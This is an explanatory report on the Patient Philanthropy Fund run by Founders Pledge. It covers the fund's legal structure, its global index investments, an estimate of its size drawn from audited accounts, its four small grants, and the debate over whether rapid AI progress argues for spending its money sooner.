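# The Patient Philanthropy Fund's money: assets, investments and grants since 2021

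## How the fund is set up and how money enters it

The Patient Philanthropy Fund (PPF) is a charitable fund for safeguarding humanity's long-term future. Founders Pledge, a London charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, pledge part of their wealth to good causes, launched it in late 2021. Donors give money now, Founders Pledge invests it in shares, and a committee is meant to give most of it away later, when a grant could be unusually effective in preventing or responding to a catastrophe. On its web page *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge calls the PPF "an emergency fund for humanity" and accepts that the right moment may be years, decades or even centuries away. The fund held about $3.25 million in November 2026. Until an exceptional need arises, the committee makes only one grant a year, of less than 1% of the fund.

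### The case for investing to give

Investing to give means investing charitable money in order to give more, or give better, later. The simplest argument for it is compound growth. If an investment earns 7% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,970 in ten years and about $750 million in 200 years, roughly 750,000 times the original amount. Founders Pledge opens its review *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) with that multiple and calls it "the mathematical reality of compound returns on investment".

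The 7% is the average real return on US shares over the past century. In the same review, Founders Pledge used it to project that the PPF's $2 million in 2024 would grow, without new donations, to about $16 million in 2054 and $128 million in 2084. Those figures assume the money doubles exactly every ten years. At 7%, doubling takes slightly longer, so the totals would be about $15 million and $116 million.

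The essay *The case for investing to give later* warns that the US stock market's record suffers from selection bias, because other stock markets did much worse and some, such as Rio de Janeiro's, ceased to exist. It cites a Credit Suisse estimate that shares worldwide returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2019. At 5%, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, roughly 1/43 of what it would reach at 7%. Since the PPF buys global shares, the 5% rate fits it better.

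The calculation also depends on the fund surviving with its purpose intact. War, confiscation, fraud, bad management or a gradual change of aims could each end it. If, for illustration, the chance of such a loss were 1% a year, the fund would have about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, and the expected multiple at 7% would fall from 750,000 to about 100,000. Most of that expected value comes from the minority of cases in which the fund survives intact.

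More money does proportionately more good only if good opportunities remain unfunded. By the time the fund spends, other donors may have funded the best ones, or a catastrophe that earlier spending might have prevented may already have happened. Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that some donors had begun to doubt the patient approach because experts now expected advanced AI sooner. It advised them to split their giving between the PPF and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends on such threats now.

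Two other arguments for waiting don't depend on a 200-year horizon. The first is that research may reveal better uses for the money than anyone knows of today, especially in a young field. The second is that a severe pandemic can develop faster than a charity can raise money, so a fund that already has cash could act sooner. Founders Pledge calls this "watch then pounce". This strategy works even if opportunities get worse on average, provided that an exceptional one occasionally appears and the fund's managers recognise it.

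### From the 2020 report to the launch

Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, set out the plan for the fund in January 2020 in *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, which describes a fund that might stay invested for centuries or even millennia. Founders Pledge then studied whether the strategy made sense and published the detailed case for it that October in *Investing to give*.

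The report's central example is a fictional donor, Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as she can. She can give it away today or invest it in an index fund, which simply holds the shares in a market index, and give it away in ten years. Founders Pledge compared the choices by multiplying three estimates:

impact of giving in ten years = impact of giving today × financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

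Persistence here is the extent to which the money still goes to high-impact work after ten years. The change in cost-effectiveness is how much more or less good a dollar does when spent on the best opportunities available then.

Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that Mary would do better by investing than by giving today, and that investing would have nine times the impact on average. The 90% range ran from a tenth of the impact of giving today to almost 40 times. In the report, money typically doubles in a decade before inflation, so returns can explain why investing usually does better, but not the ninefold average. The rest of the gain has to come from better giving opportunities. The published figures imply that these would need to do roughly four or five times as much good per dollar on average.

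That part of the estimate is based largely on a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement. Not all of them agreed, and Founders Pledge thought it somewhat plausible that cost-effectiveness would fall as more money entered the field. When it ran the same comparison for helping people alive today, where research is more mature, the average gain fell to 2.1 and the chance of doing better by waiting fell to 50%. For reducing animal suffering, the figures were 4.2 and 60%.

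The comparison also left out what Founders Pledge calls investment-like giving, such as paying for work that persuades other people to invest to give. Such a grant could grow the pool of money at least as fast as the stock market does. In the report, Founders Pledge therefore did not think it could confidently claim that investing beats giving now, but thought this plausible enough that donors should consider investing part of their money to give later. It also considered the findings a strong argument for creating a fund. None of this modelling reaches beyond ten years, so it does not directly support the 750,000-fold figure.

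The fund launched a year later. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (Hoeijmakers, 2021) dates the launch to 27 October 2021, the day of the post. Founders Pledge later gave the date as November, in both its 2024 review and its 2021 accounts, Founders for Good's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Founders For Good Ltd was then the name of the charity's UK company, now Founders Pledge Ltd. The different dates do not affect the fund's figures.

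The PPF started with $1 million of what Founders Pledge called pre-seed funding, from a group of "Founding Partners and Supporters". Many of them came from the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In reply to a question under the announcement, Founders Pledge said that early conversations had suggested $1 million was achievable, and that it was large enough for members to feel comfortable adding $100,000 or more each. The parent charity still held all its funds in cash at the end of 2021, and the PPF made its first investment in February 2022.

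### How a donation reaches the fund

Members of Founders Pledge usually give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor makes an irrevocable gift to the charity and later recommends where the money should go. On its page *Our Funds*, Founders Pledge tells members to transfer money to the PPF through its member app. Everyone else can give from a donor-advised fund held elsewhere or through one of two donation platforms, every.org and the one run by Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate more. At the launch, the public gave through a different platform, EA Funds, and gifts were tax-deductible in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

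In November 2026, Founders Pledge's own donation page, *Double your donation this Giving Season*, offered its four other funds but not the PPF. A banner on the PPF's page advertised the same matching campaign, but the match covered only gifts to Founders Pledge itself and to its Animal Welfare Fund.

Donations from the public may not be invested for months. According to Giving What We Can's donation page, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, as of April 2024, the platform passes donations on at least once a year, in January, or as soon as more than $100,000 has built up. Founders Pledge invests the money only after that transfer. A gift made in February could therefore remain uninvested for eleven months, which is a small loss for a fund with a horizon of decades. Once the gift is in the fund, the donor cannot take it back or move it elsewhere, and all investment gains stay with the fund.

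Giving What We Can accepts donations to the PPF but no longer recommends it. According to an April 2026 version of its page on the fund, it now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators whose work it has investigated and chosen to rely on, and the PPF does not currently qualify. This reflects a change in Giving What We Can's method, not a negative assessment of the fund.

Founders Pledge pays the PPF's running costs and has promised to keep doing so until the fund becomes independent, so it tells donors that 100% of each contribution goes into investments and, eventually, grants. But Founders Pledge charges processing fees on grants from its UK donor-advised funds, and a transfer to the PPF might count as such a grant, so members may want to check their account terms.

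Separate donations to Founders Pledge's operations cover the fund's running costs. According to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024), the group had $18 million of unrestricted cash at the end of 2024, enough for 19 months of expected operations. This subsidy looks secure for the near future, but it depends on Founders Pledge continuing to raise money for its own operations.

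### Who controls the money

The PPF is legally a special trust, which is money that a UK charity holds for a narrower purpose than its own. The *Charities Act 2022* defines it as property that a charity administers "on separate trusts relating only to that property". Founders Pledge Ltd is the sole trustee. The PPF joined the charity register as a "linked charity" in June 2022, according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year. It shares Founders Pledge's registration number, and Founders Pledge manages its governance, finances and audit, but it can later become a separate charity.

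The narrower purpose matters because Founders Pledge Ltd's purposes are so wide. The company's entry in the Charity Commission's register, *Founders Pledge Ltd*, includes any exclusively charitable purpose, pursued as the trustees "in their absolute discretion think fit". Unlike a gift to the PPF, an ordinary gift to the company could lawfully pay for almost any kind of charitable work, or for staff salaries.

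The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, states in *Linking Charities* (2026), its guidance for caseworkers, that linking two charities does not merge their assets or let the trustees spend one charity's money on the other's purposes. A special trust's property also stays separate from the trustee company's own, so Founders Pledge's creditors should not receive the fund's money if the company goes into liquidation. The Commission warns that the guidance does not yet reflect the 2022 Act's changes to special trusts, though the definition it quotes from the older law is worded the same as the new one. The parent's accounts must show the PPF as a restricted fund, meaning money that the charity may use only for a stated purpose, so an auditor examines it each year as part of the group.

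Founders Pledge has delegated the management of the PPF, including its grants, to a Management Committee of five. The most recent full list of their posts is in the 2024 review:

| Member | Post in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Eva Vivalt | Assistant professor of economics, University of Toronto; director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute |
| Philip Trammell | Research associate in economics, Global Priorities Institute |
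| Luke Ding | Board member, Founders Pledge; adviser to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund |
| Sjir Hoeijmakers | Chief executive, Giving What We Can |
| Max Daniel | Senior program associate, Open Philanthropy |

Some of these posts may have changed since. The fund's own page was out of date in November 2026, when it still gave Hoeijmakers's earlier job, director of research at Giving What We Can. Only Ding's position has a more recent official source, the Charity Commission's *Trustees Founders Pledge Ltd*, which listed Ding in June 2026 as one of the company's six trustees.

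The committee knows its subject well. Trammell's research on the timing of philanthropy inspired Founders Pledge's work on the question, and Hoeijmakers led the creation of the fund. Two members have also held other roles connected to the fund. Ding sits on the board that delegates power to the committee, and in 2024 Hoeijmakers ran one of the platforms that collect the public's donations. Founders Pledge provides a check from outside the committee, since its staff vet recipients and its board reviews all the company's grants.

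Donors therefore have good legal protection against Founders Pledge spending their money on something else or losing it to the company's debts, but much less against poor judgement. The trust's purpose is broad enough to cover many kinds of grant, and the committee decides whether an opportunity is exceptional enough to justify a large one. The committee could wait too long, or spend heavily on a false alarm, without breaking the terms on which people gave.

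Founders Pledge's 2020 paper *Investing to give* suggests protecting a long-lived fund through a legal duty to spend the money on charity and legal separation from Founders Pledge. The special trust creates that duty, but the separation is incomplete because the company that runs Founders Pledge remains the fund's trustee until the planned spin-out.

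## What the fund holds, how it is invested and what it has earned

The latest published size of the PPF is £2,406,904 ($3,249,320), which Founders Pledge gave on the fund's page in November 2026 without a valuation date. In its November 2024 review, Founders Pledge estimated the fund at £1.99 million ($2.58 million). Donors had contributed £1.52 million of that, and the other £470,000 came from investment gains.

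The remaining figures in the table come from the audited accounts of Founders Pledge Ltd, the UK company that acts as the fund's trustee. They cover the company's listed investments, which are holdings with a market price, such as shares and index funds. These investments are probably the PPF's, but that is an inference.

| Date | Pounds | Dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | £0 | $0 | Accounts (no listed investments) |
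| End of 2022 | £1,245,348 | Not given | Accounts, probably the PPF |
| End of 2023 | £1,734,767 | Not given | Accounts, probably the PPF |
| November 2024 | £1.99 million | $2.58 million | Three-year review |
| End of 2024 | £2,056,805 | Not given | Accounts, probably the PPF |
| Unknown; online in November 2026 | £2,406,904 | $3,249,320 | Fund page |

### Finding the fund in the audited accounts

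Founders Pledge describes the PPF in its accounts as a restricted fund but gives no balance for it, so the fund's audited size is not publicly available. The only restricted fund with its own figures is the "pledge fulfilment fund", which held £111.7 million across the whole group at the end of 2024. That total presumably includes the PPF's money.

The timing of the UK company's investments fits the PPF well. At the end of 2021, Founders Pledge had no listed investments. In 2022, the year of the PPF's first investment, it bought £1,631,926 of them and sold £390,677, a net purchase of £1,241,249. Its 2024 accounts show that it added only £29,716 that year. If these are the PPF's investments, roughly £0.28 million must have come in during 2023 to bring contributions to £1.52 million.

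The 2023 figures, which Founders Pledge repeats for comparison in its 2024 accounts, allow a test. They cover the whole group, including its American and German charities:

£1,245,348 at the start + £1,054,875 of purchases + £209,567 of gains = £2,509,790 at the end

The UK company held £1,734,767 of that closing total, £489,419 more than a year earlier. If all the gains were on the company's investments, it must also have bought £279,852 of investments. Together with the net purchases of 2022, that makes £1,521,101, almost exactly the £1.52 million of contributions given in the review.

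That result holds only if the other charities made no gains in 2023. This is plausible because they started the year with no listed investments and could have bought theirs late in the year. If they did earn part of the £209,567, the UK company must have bought more, and the total would exceed £1.52 million.

There are also few other things these investments could be. In 2022, Founders Pledge kept most of its operating money in cash and moved $1.75 million into a fixed-term deposit. It was still only planning to offer investment services for members' donor-advised funds.

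In its 2022 accounts, Founders Pledge classed the £1,245,348 as unrestricted money, although it described the PPF as restricted. This may have been a mistake, since in the comparative figures for 2023 it placed all the group's listed investments under restricted funds.

Founders Pledge also wrote that the PPF had put "just under $2 million" into an index fund in 2022. The net purchase of £1.24 million would be worth that much only at about $1.60 to the pound, far above the exchange rate that year. The full £1.63 million of purchases would be worth that much at about $1.22, so Founders Pledge may have been giving the total before subtracting the £390,677 of investments it sold. It does not explain why it sold them.

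The close match with the £1.52 million makes it likely that the UK company's listed investments are the PPF. The 2025 accounts would provide another test. If this inference is right, and the PPF still has all its investments in the same place, the UK company's holdings should lie on a plausible path from £2.06 million to £2.41 million. As of June 2026, the Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd* ran only to 2024. It gives only the group's income and spending, so it cannot settle the question, but accounts that stated the PPF's balance would.

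### New money and market gains

The same accounts can be used to separate donations from investment returns. The split for 2023 relies on the assumption that the UK company made all the group's gains.

| Year | Net purchases | Change in market value | Value at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £1,241,249 | £4,099 | £1,245,348 |
| 2023 | £279,852 (inferred) | £209,567 (inferred) | £1,734,767 |
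| 2024 | £29,716 | £292,322 | £2,056,805 |

In the fund's first year, almost all of its money came from contributions, and its investments barely gained. Since then, most of the growth has come from the market. In 2024, rising investment prices accounted for 91% of the fund's increase.

Even the £29,716 may be dividends that Founders Pledge reinvested, rather than new donations. It equals 1.7% of the investments' value at the start of 2024, about what a global share fund might pay in dividends. The November 2024 review supports this reading, since the £1.52 million of contributions it reports matches the purchases of 2022 and 2023 alone. If these are the PPF's investments, at most £29,716 of new donations entered the market in 2024, which is little for a fund that hopes to grow far larger. Some donations may still have been in cash at the end of the year.

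The holdings gained 16.9% in 2024 from price changes alone, or 18.6% if the additions were reinvested dividends, which would also count towards the return. The inferred gain for 2023 is about 15%, assuming that the year's purchases were made around mid-year. A return for 2022 would be of little use without the purchase dates, because the money was in the market for only part of the year.

Each of these figures should be close to the sterling return of the Vanguard index fund that holds the PPF's money, because an investor in an index fund earns what the fund earns, apart from differences caused by the dates of purchases and sales. Founders Pledge's three-year review does not make this comparison year by year, but a reader can further test whether the accounts and the PPF match by checking whether the Vanguard fund returned about 15% in 2023 and 18% or 19% in 2024.

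The fund's growth since the end of 2024 is harder to tell. The value on the fund page is £350,099 (17%) higher than the figure for that date. The fund therefore grew by 17% in one year if the page's value dates from the end of 2025, or by about 9% a year if it dates from November 2026. Both rates include any new donations, so the investment return may have been lower.

### Figures that are easy to misread

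The 30% gain in the 2024 review is the total return over about 33 months, starting with the first investment in February 2022. If all £1.52 million had been invested at the start, that would be about 10% a year. Because some of the money apparently arrived in 2023, the rate is closer to 11%. Neither rate is adjusted for inflation, which was high for much of that period, so neither is directly comparable with the long-run real returns of 5% or 7% in the case for patient giving.

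In the review, Founders Pledge also described the fund's returns as "continuous". The fund did gain over the whole period, but its apparent gain in 2022 was only 0.3% of that year's net purchases.

The review also contains two figures for the fund's size. Founders Pledge wrote that the PPF's funds "currently total $2M" and later put them at $2.58 million. The second figure is better because it comes with a breakdown and an equivalent in pounds (£1.99 million). The $2 million figure, which is 22% lower, could be the $1.97 million of contributions or the £1.99 million with the wrong currency sign.

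Between the 2024 review and the 2026 fund page, the fund's value rose by 21% in pounds but 26% in dollars, because Founders Pledge converted the earlier figure at about $1.30 to the pound and the later one at $1.35. At the older rate, the latest value would be about $3.12 million, roughly $130,000 less than the published figure. The pound figures are a better guide to the fund's record because its audited accounts are in pounds.

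Pledges cause much more confusion. A Founders Pledge member's pledge is only a promise, and the money need not go to the PPF or even pass through Founders Pledge, so pledge totals don't show how much the PPF has received. Members had pledged about $9.5 billion by the end of 2022, according to Founders Pledge. In 2024, 130 new members pledged another $549 million.

The group's investments are also a poor substitute. The Charity Commission's register lists Founders Pledge's long-term investments as £2.52 million at the end of 2023, about 45% more than the UK company's holdings. A year later, the group had £46.8 million of listed investments, having bought £44.4 million in 2024, while the UK company had £2.06 million. The register's figure of £799,739 for investment gains in 2023 also covers the group, and is nearly four times the £209,567 gain that accounts for the rise in its listed investments.

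The "Currently invested" figure on the fund page is probably the current value of the investments, including gains, rather than the total donors have paid in, because it is far above the £1.52 million of contributions reported in 2024.

### One fund of global shares

The PPF's money is in the Vanguard FTSE Global All Cap Index Fund, which Founders Pledge chose in 2021 on the advice of an Investment Committee. The fund tracks an index of large, medium-sized and small companies (hence "all cap") in developed and emerging markets, with each company weighted in proportion to its market value.

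The global fund spreads the money across thousands of companies in many countries, so the PPF does not depend on one national market or on a manager's skill at picking shares. It still depends on how shares perform as a whole, and large American companies have a heavy weight in the fund because of their high market values. The fund also has currency risk. When the pound rises, foreign shares are worth less in pounds if their local prices stay the same.

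Founders Pledge calls the fund "low-fee" but does not state the charge in its review or on the PPF's page. A charge of 0.2% a year, for example, would cost about £4,800 on £2.41 million. Founders Pledge has promised to pay the PPF's running costs, but that does not cover the investment charge, which a fund takes out of its own assets. If shares returned 5% a year, an extra charge of half a percentage point would leave the PPF about 13% smaller after 30 years.

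The choice is consistent with Founders Pledge's wider investment policy. In its 2024 accounts, the charity says it accepts short- and medium-term swings in value in pursuit of long-term gains. It does not manage investments in-house, and its trustees consider speculative assets case by case.

When the PPF reaches $10 million, Founders Pledge plans to broaden its strategy by adding "active and mission-aligned options" and working with more research partners. Active investing means choosing particular assets in the hope of beating the market or serving another aim, and it usually costs more than an index fund. It makes sense to wait, because active investing also takes staff time, and much of that expense is the same for a small fund as for a large one. At $3.25 million, the PPF would have to roughly triple before the change took effect.

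### Should an emergency fund hold only shares?

The PPF has no regular bills and makes only small annual grants, so it can wait for share prices to recover after a crash unless it finds an exceptional opportunity at the same time. Households have less freedom, and most people keep their emergency savings in cash because they may need them when share prices are low.

A severe pandemic or a great-power war could create an urgent need for money and depress share prices at the same time. In early 2020, as COVID-19 spread, global share prices fell by about a third in a few weeks. A similar fall would cut the PPF from £2.41 million to about £1.61 million just when its committee might want to spend. Selling the index fund would be quick, but it would lock in the loss.

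Suppose instead that the fund kept a fifth of its money in cash. After the same fall it would have about £1.77 million, or 10% more than without the cash. But if shares returned 5% a year after inflation and cash returned 1%, the cash would lower the fund's return by 0.8 percentage points a year. After about twelve years, the lost growth would cancel out the benefit in such a crash. So a cash reserve makes most sense if the committee expects to need the money within the next decade or so, and less if it expects to wait several decades.

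Cash is also at risk if the bank holding it fails. Silicon Valley Bank, one of Founders Pledge's banks, collapsed in March 2023, and Founders Pledge then drew up a new short-term investment plan with its trustees and Investment Committee. Short-dated government bonds would reduce the reliance on banks but, like cash, would probably return less than shares over long periods.

Holding only shares is reasonable for a fund that might wait for decades, but harder to defend if the danger is near. Donors who expect advanced AI within a few years have reason to want at least part of an emergency fund in safer assets, even if that means less growth.

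### The case for more AI shares

Some people who worry about AI argue instead for buying more shares in AI companies. If AI advances quickly, these shares may rise a lot, giving the fund more money at a time when spending on reducing AI risk may be especially useful. This approach is sometimes called mission hedging.

As a made-up example, suppose that fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. With fast progress, £100 of AI shares becomes £200 and £100 of global shares becomes £140. With slow progress, the AI shares fall to £60 and the global shares rise to £120. Both investments are worth £130 on average. But if each pound does twice as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares produce 15% more good on average than the global shares.

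The argument fails if money does less good when progress is fast. This could happen if other donors had also grown rich from AI shares and already funded the best work, or if progress were so fast that little time was left to spend the money usefully. If each pound did only half as much good with fast progress as with slow, the global shares would be about 19% ahead in the same example.

The strategy could fail even if the forecast about AI were right, because share prices already reflect much of the expected growth and AI shares could crash shortly before the fund needs to sell them. The PPF already owns shares in many of these companies through its global index fund, which holds the listed firms that design AI chips and run data centres in proportion to their market value. Buying more would concentrate the fund further in one industry. It could also create the appearance of a conflict of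 interest if the fund later paid for work to restrain companies whose shares it owned.

These objections do not rule out a small extra holding, but they make a large one hard to justify without a clear view of when money for AI safety will be most useful. The plan for $10 million does not settle the question. "Mission-aligned" could mean buying more AI shares as a hedge or avoiding AI companies because their products might increase the risks the fund exists to reduce.

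## What the fund has granted and when it would spend more

The PPF exists to make large grants but has not yet made one. By November 2026, Founders Pledge had reported four small grants from the fund, totaling $11,993. Founders Pledge says on the fund's page that the PPF makes a large grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity" arises, and until then makes a small annual grant of less than 1% of the fund. In its 2024 review, Founders Pledge gave the range as 0.1% to 1%, or about $3,250 to $32,500 at the fund's latest value.

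### Who decides, and what counts as extraordinary

The Management Committee decides on grants of both kinds. Charities cannot easily apply, because Founders Pledge gives conflicting instructions. On the fund's page, Founders Pledge says it accepts requests for funding and links to a place to apply. But in November 2026, its *Requests for funding* invited only education and work-related training programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On the donation platform every.org, Founders Pledge asks charities not to send unsolicited applications. A charity working on pandemics or AI therefore has no obvious way to apply, and in an emergency the committee would have to find recipients itself.

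The fund has not published a test for what counts as "extraordinary". At the launch, Hoeijmakers referred readers to the fund's website for its grantmaking policy, but in November 2026 the fund's page had little more than the two-part rule. Founders Pledge had listed an initial grantmaking policy among the tasks of the fund's first phase, so the committee may have a fuller one that is not public. Donors cannot tell how likely or severe a danger must be, how much of the fund the committee could spend on it, or how many members must agree.

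Founders Pledge has instead given examples of what could lead the fund to spend more. Christian Ruhl and Tom Barnes (2022), in *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, give as their main example a pandemic that could threaten humanity's survival. They also mention an unforeseen crisis that needs hundreds of millions of dollars at once. *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* gives another possible trigger, the departure of a major funder from an important field.

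Under the rule, an extraordinary time is a reason to spend, even without a particular need or opportunity. When Founders Pledge explained in November 2024 why the fund had made no large grant, it wrote only that "no outsized need or opportunity" had demanded one. It did not say whether the time was extraordinary, which is what donors worried about AI most want to know.

### The four grants

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
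|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of funders | A report on the funding of nuclear security | $2,000 |
| September 2023 | Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund | Work to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons | $2,000 |
| August 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank | Advice to the UK government on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
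| September 2025 | METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems | Measuring what AI can do on its own and how long a task it can complete | $5,393 |

The grants total less than 0.4% of the fund's latest stated value. The largest, to METR, was about 0.17% of that value and was probably £4,000 converted into dollars.

Founders Pledge listed no 2026 grant on the fund's page as of 22 November. The three previous grants came in August or September, so the committee may have been late or skipped the year. The page could also be missing a 2026 grant, since it omits the one from 2022.

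Founders Pledge writes in its summary of the 2025 impact report that the fund kept its money invested, made the METR grant and otherwise held its reserves that year. It calls this "a quiet year" and presents it as exactly what safeguarding the long-term future looks like. A quiet year fits the fund's design, but it could also mean that the fund missed a good time to spend more. To judge the decision to wait, donors would need to know which larger opportunities the committee considered and why it turned them down.

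### What the 2022 grant produced

Only the first grant has an output that can be traced to the PPF. In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced that it would leave the field after a final three-year, $30 million project. The PPF's committee asked Founders Pledge's researchers to look for funding opportunities that its exit might create.

The researchers interviewed experts, including current and former grantmakers. They concluded that giving $1,500 to $2,000 directly to an organisation working on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic, so they proposed paying Alexandra Toma, the executive director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, to write a short analysis for other funders. They thought the analysis might well achieve little but had a small chance of improving a much larger funding decision. The committee consulted one more expert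 and agreed.

Founders Pledge had asked for 1,500 to 2,000 words and received more than 4,500. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), the resulting paper, credits the PPF with part of its funding. Toma estimated that the field would be short of about $5 million a year after 2023, since MacArthur had given about $15 million a year and Longview Philanthropy, which was entering the field, expected to give about $10 million. Before the grant, Founders Pledge had roughly estimated the shortfall at more than $7 million.

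Toma argued that replacing MacArthur's money would not be enough, because the field had long been underfunded. Funding commitments over the next three years could shape it for decades. MacArthur's exit could also be healthy in some cases, since it might lead weak organisations to merge or close. As the head of a network of nuclear funders, Toma knew the field well but also had a professional interest in attracting money to it. Founders Pledge wrote that the committee had no strong view on whether funders should step in.

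For $2,000, this was useful work. It gave prospective funders a clearer estimate of the gap and a list of questions to ask before filling it. But Founders Pledge does not name any funder that changed its plans as a result. It later thought the money might have been better spent on a more quantitative analysis, with forecasts of whether another large funder would enter the field.

The PPF is supposed to be saving for emergencies such as a major funder's exit, but it had at most about $2 million in 2022, which would have covered less than half of the first year's gap. Toma stressed that large, multi-year commitments let organisations take risks and attract talent in a way that small, restricted grants do not.

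### What a small grant can show about readiness

Founders Pledge gives four reasons for the small grants. The grants build a track record, so that the fund becomes "nimble and experienced enough for eventual large-scale deployment". They also help develop the field of patient philanthropy, show donors how the committee makes decisions, and may inspire others to give.

By those standards, the 2022 grant did well. The committee asked a relevant question, the researchers rejected an obvious but weak answer, and Founders Pledge published its reasoning and its doubts. Outsiders can learn less from the three later grants, because the fund's page links to a dedicated explanation of only the first grant. It is also hard to connect the PPF's $2,000 with any particular result, because Longview's fund pools donations.

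None of the four grants tested the hardest parts of moving millions of dollars. For a large grant, the committee would have to agree that it was time to spend, sell part of the index fund, check that the recipient could use the money well, and monitor the results. It might have to do all this within days. Founders Pledge does not state how long the 2022 decision took, and that grant was not urgent.

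A rehearsal would be a better test. Founders Pledge could give the committee details of a fictional outbreak on a Monday, ask for a draft $1 million grant by Friday, and publish what went wrong. It could also make the annual grant larger. A grant at the 1% limit would be about six times the one to METR, enough to pay for a separate piece of research whose results outsiders could assess.

Founders Pledge's other grantmaking is stronger evidence of readiness. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) spends money on reducing these risks now. The fund is part of a programme whose 2025 grants included $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. The programme also gave $250,000 for talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts. Ruhl and Barnes argue that lessons from the GCR Fund would help the PPF find the right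 recipients in a crisis. This makes sense while both funds belong to Founders Pledge, but after its spin-out, the PPF would need its own staff or an agreement to keep using Founders Pledge's.

### Has AI made this the time to spend?

At the launch, Inside Philanthropy (2021), a news site that covers charitable giving, described the PPF as a project for "spending less", when other critics wanted philanthropists to spend more. Rapid progress in AI has since made the objection to saving more specific. If advanced AI arrives within a few years and goes badly, money saved for later may be worthless. Even if it goes well, the most important decisions may already have been made without the fund's help.

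Charities also need time to turn money into results. A new AI safety group has to hire people, learn which projects work and earn the trust of the companies or governments it hopes to influence. A large grant in the final months before a crisis cannot make up for the lack of several years of that experience.

Other donors' plans strengthen the case for giving now. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, predicts that a large amount of philanthropic money will reach the field, though slowly and unevenly. It urges donors who can act quickly to give before that money arrives and to start projects that the largest funders will neglect. If the PPF's investments doubled while other funding for the same work grew tenfold, the PPF's share of the total would fall by about 80%.

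Whether waiting still makes sense depends largely on how soon money might stop being able to help. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance of this each year and the fund earned 5% a year after inflation, the expected value of its money after ten years would be about 57% of what it is today. Giving opportunities would have to become about 1.8 times as good to make up the difference, or 5.7 times as good if the annual chance were 20%.

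The figures in Founders Pledge's 2020 report imply a four- to fivefold improvement over ten years, enough to justify waiting in the first case but not in the second. But the survey behind that estimate predates much of the recent progress in AI, and some of the expected improvement may already have happened. The calculation also understates the value of waiting, because the PPF's purpose is not limited to AI. If humanity came through the arrival of advanced AI safely, the fund could still spend its money on other dangers.

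### The case for holding on

Waiting is useful if nobody yet knows what to fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, made this point in a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*. Tallinn was unsure when advanced AI would arrive, and said that even if money were certain to stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. This is a good argument against rushing, but a weaker argument for giving away almost nothing, since small early grants are one way to find out what works.

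*Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast episode, makes the most ambitious recent case for holding money. Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss early-stage work on how philanthropists should prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during this period rather than before it, because by then investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold and AI workers could do research that charities now struggle to hire people for. For example, a donor could pay for huge amounts of work on defences against pandemics or on understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

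MacAskill and Davidson also discuss objections to their view, including the risks that new money crowds out their own and that a richer world offers worse opportunities. MacAskill worries that philanthropy may depend on slow, real-world learning that extra AI workers could not speed up. If so, a donor who waited would have plenty of money and labour but too little experience to use them well.

MacAskill and Davidson's argument applies only partly to the PPF. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small donor can spend everything on today's best opportunities without exhausting them. With about $3.25 million, the PPF is small by that standard. It also holds global shares, so it should not count on returns as high as those they have in mind. But they recommend legal commitments to stop donors' aims from drifting during a long period of saving,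 and the PPF's special trust already provides one.

Their strategy also depends on acting fast at the right moment. If an intelligence explosion lasted only months, a committee that had never made a large grant could miss much of it while deciding whether the time was extraordinary enough.

Another reason to hold money is that a severe pandemic or a war could leave survivors in need of food, medicine and working institutions just as other donors had lost much of their wealth. This supports keeping a reserve even if such a disaster may be near, but not necessarily a reserve of more than 99% of the fund. However, the PPF is small enough that spending a large part of it now would leave little for later.

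### The committee and its critics

The clearest recent statement from a committee member comes from Philip Trammell's comments in December 2025. He was replying to *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025), an essay mainly about global poverty. Bouchard also argued that emergencies do not require a special fund, because donors can invest their own money and existing foundations can change their spending, and doubted that the PPF would still exist in 100 years.

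Another commenter replied that big foundations may react slowly, and that donors' private savings are not irrevocably committed to charity. The second point is the stronger defence of the PPF, since its donors cannot take their money back. The first point holds only if the PPF reacts faster than the foundations.

Trammell argues that people tend to prefer benefits sooner just because they are sooner, and that they give their descendants' interests less weight than their own. Someone who cares equally about every generation should therefore save more than most people do. Until patient donors supply a large share of the funding, he thought, there is probably some later date at which giving would do more good than giving now. He did not claim that waiting 100 years must be better.

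Bouchard then asked, among many other questions, what the case for patience assumes about advanced AI. Trammell replied in general terms that such considerations probably did not outweigh the central argument, then added "But they might". The comments did not cover how soon advanced AI would arrive, so it is unclear from them what Trammell would advise the PPF to do about it.

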